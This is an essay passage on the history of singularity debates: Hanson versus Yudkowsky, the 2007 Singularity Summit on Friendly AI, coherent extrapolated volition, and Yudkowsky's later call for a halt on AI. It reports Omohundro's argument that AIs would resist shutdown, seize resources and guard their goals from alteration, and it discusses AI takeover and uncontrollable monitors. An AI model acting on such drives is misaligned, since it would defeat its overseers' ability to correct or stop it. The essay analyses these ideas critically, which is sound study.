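The economist Robin Hanson made a more detailed case for gradual and shared progress. He and Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. Farming and industry had each sped up economic growth enormously, and Hanson thought machine intelligence might one day make the world economy double in weeks. But he doubted that one small project could outgrow everyone else combined, because innovations mostly consist of many small improvements and spread to other firms, and firms buy from and copy each other. He expected AI to need a vast stock of knowledge and tools, which no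 single team would build alone.

Yudkowsky answered that economic history is the wrong comparison because inventors' brains stayed the same throughout it, whereas an AI that rewrites its own methods of thought would change the inventor. He also pointed out that our ancestors' brains changed relatively little between apes and humans, yet their powers grew enormously, and they did not trade the improvements with chimpanzees. He suggested that a few deep insights might similarly make one team's AI far more powerful without the gains being shared.

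Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has clearly won the argument. The large language models of the 2020s learned from a huge amount of human writing, as Hanson would expect, and several companies have stayed within months of each other. But the basic design of these models is simple and surprisingly general, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. They mainly disagree about how much better AI gets at improving itself before competitors catch up, and that is only now becoming measurable.

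### Recent evidence on AI improving AI

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes skilled people, for models to complete it with a 50% success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years on its mostly software tasks and had reached about an hour by March 2025, and the growth has since sped up.

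These results support the core claim of accelerating change more than the strong claim. The curve was exponential for years, but extending it at the old rate would have underestimated later progress.

The kind of task matters for the intelligence explosion because writing software is a good part of AI research. AI has therefore already started helping to build AI, before reaching the threshold in Yudkowsky's post, a mind smarter than the smartest human. But task length doesn't measure *k*. Companies have also been spending far more on chips and staff, which could produce faster progress too. The evidence is consistent with the loop, but it doesn't show how strong the loop is or whether it would continue if spending stopped growing.

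*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research organization Forethought, divides the loop by what AI improves. In a software explosion, AI improves algorithms and training methods. In an AI-technology explosion, it also improves chip designs, and in a full-stack explosion it takes over chip production as well. Software can change in days but factories take years, so only a software explosion could approach the pace Yudkowsky described. It is also the type that could happen inside one company. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and much of world industry, and would look more like Hanson's picture.

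### Whether the division is fair, and who used it

The people Yudkowsky named do not each fit into a single school. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", as Sandberg summarizes it, includes a feedback loop in which each generation of technology builds the next and success attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Kurzweil could therefore answer the 2099 example by saying that his curves already allow for smarter designers, though it is unclear whether he can know how much to allow for them. Vinge belongs to two schools, because he used the accelerationists' method to reach his event horizon. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, assumed a few more decades of exponential improvement in computing and derived superhuman intellect from that. The two positions are consistent, because an event horizon only prevents prediction of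 what lies beyond it.

Yudkowsky's history of the term is also a little too simple. He said the event horizon was the original meaning of "Singularity", since Vinge had coined the term. Chalmers dates Vinge's first use in print to 1983, but both Chalmers and Sandberg quote an earlier passage. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. That passage combined acceleration and the event horizon, two of the meanings Yudkowsky separated, before Vinge used the term in print.

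The scheme still holds up well as a guide to the main arguments. Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity", including a crisis brought on by growing complexity and a shift to a new form of social organization. He agreed that Yudkowsky's three were the major groupings, and credited Nick Bostrom with noticing them in 1998. Sandberg also asked whether a singularity would be local or global, and fast or slow. Those questions distinguish Hanson's views from Yudkowsky's better than the three schools do, since both men expected machine intelligence to transform the world.

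Chalmers called the scheme a "useful taxonomy" in a footnote and then kept only the intelligence explosion as the core sense of the word. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, adopted all three schools in *FAI FAQ draft*, but moved the intelligence explosion to the top of the list and accelerating change to the bottom. Yudkowsky wrote on his website that the term had picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and that his kind of Singularity had little to do with Moore's law. He told readers to forget the word, then described the intelligence explosion without it.

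## The 2007 case for Friendly AI and how it reached the public

Yudkowsky's second talk in San Francisco, "The Challenge of Friendly AI", was about the goals a self-improving AI would have. It came near the end of the summit, shortly before the dialogue with Kurzweil. He argued mainly that an AI could have any of a great many kinds of mind and that people have often been wrong about morality. This account relies on Bailey's report from the summit and on Yudkowsky's writings from 2004 to 2011, rather than on the transcripts in MIRI's archive.

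### One small dot

Yudkowsky thought it made no sense to ask what "an AI" would do. In his five-minute introduction from the same year, he said that all humans have the same cognitive architecture. They occupy "one small dot" in the space of all possible minds, and "AI" means everything outside it. An AI with nanotechnology might feed the hungry or wipe out humanity, depending on its makeup. Salamon, a researcher at the institute, borrowed the image for the 2009 summit and compared talking about AIs in general to talking about animals that aren't starfish.

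If this is right, intelligence alone doesn't produce kindness, so someone has to build it in. The argument doesn't show that disaster is likely, though. Most possible arrangements of bricks would fall down, but most buildings stay up, because builders don't choose arrangements at random.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also spoke in 2007, made much the same objection in a 2010 blog post. He attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built advanced AI without proof of its friendliness would very probably end the human race. He complained that he could find no clear written argument for it, so he pieced one together. In his version, a mind drawn at random would probably not be friendly, human values are fragile enough that getting them slightly wrong could be disastrous, and self-improvement might be too fast to stop. Goertzel replied that nobody intended to draw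 a mind at random. His own plan, as Bailey describes it, was to release AI "babies" into virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people would teach and socialize them.

The complaint was only partly fair. Salamon had organized the 2009 talk around four claims: intelligence can transform the world, an intelligence explosion may be sudden, an uncontrolled one would kill us, and a controlled one could save us. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues published a short paper on catastrophic risk in 2010. But neither the talk nor the paper included what Goertzel wanted, a detailed argument that a carefully raised, roughly human-like AI would turn out badly. Muehlhauser, the institute's director, took the matter up with him in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). He first listed their points of agreement, including that humanity was on a risky course.

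### The ancient Greeks

Yudkowsky asked his audience to imagine which values the ancient Greeks would have chosen for an AI if they had known how to give it any values they liked. Bailey concluded that such an AI would have vetoed modern civilization, which outlawed slavery and gave women rights.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky make the argument in print in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), where the imagined programmer is Archimedes. We are probably in his position, since some of what we now think decent will presumably horrify our descendants, and we can't tell which parts. An AI that permanently enforced our values would also preserve our mistakes.

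An AI whose values are free to change is no safer than one whose values are fixed, since most changes would be for the worse. Bostrom and Yudkowsky noted that the ancient Greeks could not have improved on their own ethics by building an AI whose moral code changed at random. Archimedes would have needed an AI that could recognize the abolition of slavery as progress, even though he might not have.

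One can object that the example assumes its conclusion. We call abolition progress because we hold modern values, and a Greek slave-owner would have thought the veto a success. But Yudkowsky doesn't need to refute the slave-owner, because anyone who believes that moral views have improved and could improve further already has a reason not to freeze them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky had proposed his answer three years earlier, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would be given a way to work out what people would want if they knew more, instead of a list of what they want now. He illustrated the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You guess that the diamond is in box A, so you choose A, but it is in box B. Your decision is for A, but your "volition", in his sense, is for B, because you would choose B if you knew where the diamond was.

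The AI would do this for humanity as a whole, working out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and acting where the results agreed. Yudkowsky named three ways the answer could be unreliable. "Spread" is uncertainty about what a person's volition would be, "muddle" is contradiction within it, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. He did not think the theory was finished. He wrote that the document would stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that the insight had taken two days.

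The proposal works fairly well for the Greeks. Aristotle defended slavery partly by claiming that some people are slaves by nature, a factual mistake that more knowledge could correct. The AI would also consult the slaves. But many owners presumably kept slaves because it was convenient, and it's not obvious that knowing more or thinking faster would have changed their minds.

A deeper problem is that programmers would have to decide how to do the extrapolating before switching the machine on. They would have to choose how much more we should know, who counts as "we", and which of our wishes about ourselves the AI should honour. These are moral questions, and an ancient Greek programmer might have answered them by defining humanity's better judgment as that of educated free men with leisure to think. The original dilemma therefore recurs in the choice of procedure. Yudkowsky tried to limit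 the damage by letting the extrapolated wishes revise the procedure itself, but the first version still determines who gets to revise it.

Robin Hanson objected on political grounds that Friendly AI meant "a God to rule over us all". Under Yudkowsky's 2004 design, if our extrapolated volition were against having such an AI, the system was supposed to replace itself with something else or shut down in an orderly way. That protects people only if the AI has worked out their wishes correctly, because by then nobody could overrule it.

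### What other speakers proposed

Omohundro argued at the same summit that most AIs would behave alike in some respects, even if AIs can be almost anything. He began with circular preferences, which waste effort. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving from one city to the next and burn fuel for nothing. A self-improving system would look for such flaws in itself and remove them. Omohundro said he could prove that a system without them must act as a rational economic agent, which chooses whatever action best serves its goals on average, given its beliefs.

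He derived four drives from this. Whatever its goal, such an agent will tend to use resources efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources, and look for new ways to achieve its goal. A chess program would resist being switched off because it can't win games while it is off, and it might want a spaceship because most resources are in space. Omohundro added that explicit goals could override the drives, though with a tradeoff. The proof is about an ideal agent, and a real one may keep a flaw that isn't worth the effort of finding. But the drives don't require perfect rationality, since a fairly competent planner with a long-term goal could also notice that being switched off would prevent it from succeeding.

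Omohundro's remedy was to choose the AI's goals carefully, after wide discussion that included people who were not technologists. According to Bailey, the values he hoped to teach included happiness, love, compassion and beauty. The Greek example is a problem for this remedy. Omohundro also expected an AI to protect its goals from alteration, even by locking away copies of them, so it would defend any mistakes made in the discussion.

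J. Storrs Hall, who wrote a book on machine conscience, addressed the need for moral change. In *Revising Asimov's Three Laws* (Singularity News, 2007), he compares writing fixed rules for future AIs to expecting Hammurabi's laws to cover the Enron scandal. Bailey found that Hammurabi did have a rule about fraudulent herdsmen, who had to repay ten times the loss. Hall wanted something more like a conscience, which people develop through their upbringing. His own first law was that a robot should understand as much as possible, and he cited Socrates for the view that knowledge is the only good. That view is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's space of minds, where an AI whose only goal was to win at chess would use any new knowledge for that goal.

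Hall also wanted robots to be open source. He said that corporations have no conscience either, but auditors can inspect their books. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because auditors understand account books, whereas nobody can simply read the billions of learned numbers that largely make up today's AI models. Publishing an AI also lets other people copy it and remove whatever conscience its makers gave it.

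James Hughes doubted that an AI's good motives would last. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), a cartoon robot swears on Wikipedia's entry for "Honor" not to kill anyone, then goes off to edit the entry. Omohundro expected AIs to guard their goals, and both men could be right at different stages of an AI's development. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from late 2008, Yudkowsky expected a badly designed AI to change its values by accident while it improved itself haphazardly. Once it was smart enough to improve itself reliably, it would freeze whatever values it then had. A Friendly AI would therefore need a guarantee of stable values before it began rewriting itself.

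Hughes preferred to rely on institutions:

- Governments and security firms would watch for dangerous software, much as they already did for viruses. Hughes's example was the Storm worm, whose network of hijacked computers attacked researchers who tried to examine it.
- Human beings would enhance their own intelligence so as to keep up.
- People would need licences for dangerous AI, as they do for cars. Perhaps only governments should own the most powerful systems, as with nuclear weapons, although Hughes offered this only as a thought for discussion.

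Bailey objected to government ownership, arguing that governments had killed most of the victims of twentieth-century violence. Hughes also saw a weakness in the monitoring plan, because the monitors would probably need powerful AI themselves and might not be able to control it. And he worried that Friendly AI might be unethical if the machine has a mind like ours, since forcing it always to put human interests first may be a poor way to treat it. Yudkowsky's two arguments don't address this concern.

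### The dialogue with Kurzweil

Yudkowsky, Hughes and Christine Peterson then questioned Kurzweil. MIRI's archive for 2007 has no other item under Kurzweil's name, so his remarks in Bailey's report, including his answer to Norvig about GDP, probably come from this session. Kurzweil predicted that within 15 years a $1,000 laptop would have enough computing power to simulate a human brain, and that AI would arrive before 2030.

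Yudkowsky disagreed with Kurzweil about dates. A week earlier, he had been a guest on Coast to Coast AM, a late-night American radio show best known for UFOs and the paranormal. According to the show's *Artificial Intelligence & The Singularity* (2007), he was sceptical of forecasts for 2020 to 2030 because nobody yet understood the mind well enough to build a smarter one. Kurzweil's date has held up better, since AI made enormous progress in the 2020s without the understanding that Yudkowsky thought it would need.

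They also differed about who would become superintelligent. According to Bailey's summary, Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, so AI never has to take over from them. That would make Friendly AI less urgent if it happened before anyone built a separate superintelligence.

### What reached the press and the audience

Although Yudkowsky had told reporters in 2006 that the outcome could be very good or very bad, attendees could easily leave Stanford thinking mainly about Kurzweil. One attendee's blog, Science and Reason, introduced the subject through Kurzweil's books and called him perhaps its most visible exponent.

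Press coverage gave AI risk more prominence in 2007, usually alongside science fiction. In *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, a preview for the *San Francisco Chronicle*, Abate (2007) led with computers that improve themselves "without the approval of their former masters" and asked whether the result would be the kindly android from *Star Trek* or a mob of killer machines. The Associated Press led with novelty, opening with black holes and machines smarter than their makers, but it also paraphrased Yudkowsky's greatest fear, that a brilliant inventor would create a self-improving, amoral AI that turned hostile. Bailey led with risk, asking whether AIs would keep humans as pets or turn the Earth into computing material, and ended by hoping that the institute would build Friendly AI first.

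Other coverage was less helpful. Slashdot's *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit* opened with the famous names, Kurzweil and Brooks, then quoted Good on the intelligence explosion, and drew 543 comments. A writer for the technology site ZDNet admired Omohundro's expensive leather jacket, a remark Omohundro quoted with amusement. Coast to Coast AM reported that Yudkowsky expected AIs to be ethical. He may have been describing the AI he hoped to build, but as a prediction about AI in general, that is nearly the opposite of what he argued.

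*Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), an attendee's account, reported no consensus among the audience on whether a singularity would help or harm people, or whether one would happen at all.

### The charge of religion

In 2008 the *Guardian* ran a headline asking whether machines would outsmart man. The sharpest criticism, though, was of the people making the forecasts. John Horgan, Kurzweil's opponent in the San Jose debate, wrote that year in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that the singularity was a religious vision, not a scientific one. He thought its believers longed for transcendence, and that neuroscience was much too far from understanding the brain to provide it.

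Kurzweil had already answered this kind of criticism in *The Singularity Is Near*. He said he had started studying technology trends to time his inventions, not to find a substitute for religion. That explains where his interest came from, but it doesn't show that he is free of wishful thinking. Horgan's comparison has a similar limitation, because people may hope for immortality and still be right about computers. One has to check the forecasts themselves.

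Hughes had made a more useful version of the charge at the 2007 summit. He said that belief in a coming millennium produces identifiable biases, such as assuming that everything will turn out well, or hoping that "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab will solve the world's problems. Yudkowsky was largely free of the first bias by then, since he no longer trusted a Singularity to go well by itself. The second applied to him more, because his small institute did hope to design the AI on which everything would depend.

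Horgan admitted in a later interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that in 2008 he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. Many in the general audience probably made the same mistake, since even a journalist who covered the subject did.

### From building it to banning it

Yudkowsky later changed his public position, mostly on what people should do. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard wanted the Stanford summit to include advocates of regulating intelligent machines. Hibbard (2006) thought that Yudkowsky was clear about the dangers of AI but had contempt for regulation. Seven years later Yudkowsky still thought the institute should work directly on making AI friendly, an approach he describes in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) as "just go do it". He told Horgan in the later interview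 that he couldn't see how any law could delay AI for very long on a planet already full of computers.

By 2023 he was asking for such laws. In March he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and he repeated the case in a TED talk that year. According to *a transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he expected people to solve the problem if they had unlimited time and retries. But he thought a method that worked on weaker systems could fail on the first one smarter than us, and that nobody would then be alive to correct it.

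In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that developers train modern AIs without understanding what results, and so can't choose the AIs' goals. This is the same argument about the space of minds that Yudkowsky made in 2007, when he hoped his institute could learn to aim for a good part of that space. By 2025 he wanted an international treaty to stop everyone from trying.

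That brought him closer to Hughes, who had recommended international controls in 2007 and said there might be technology "we need to talk about banning". But Hughes had suggested that governments might own the most powerful systems, whereas Yudkowsky did not want governments to build them either.
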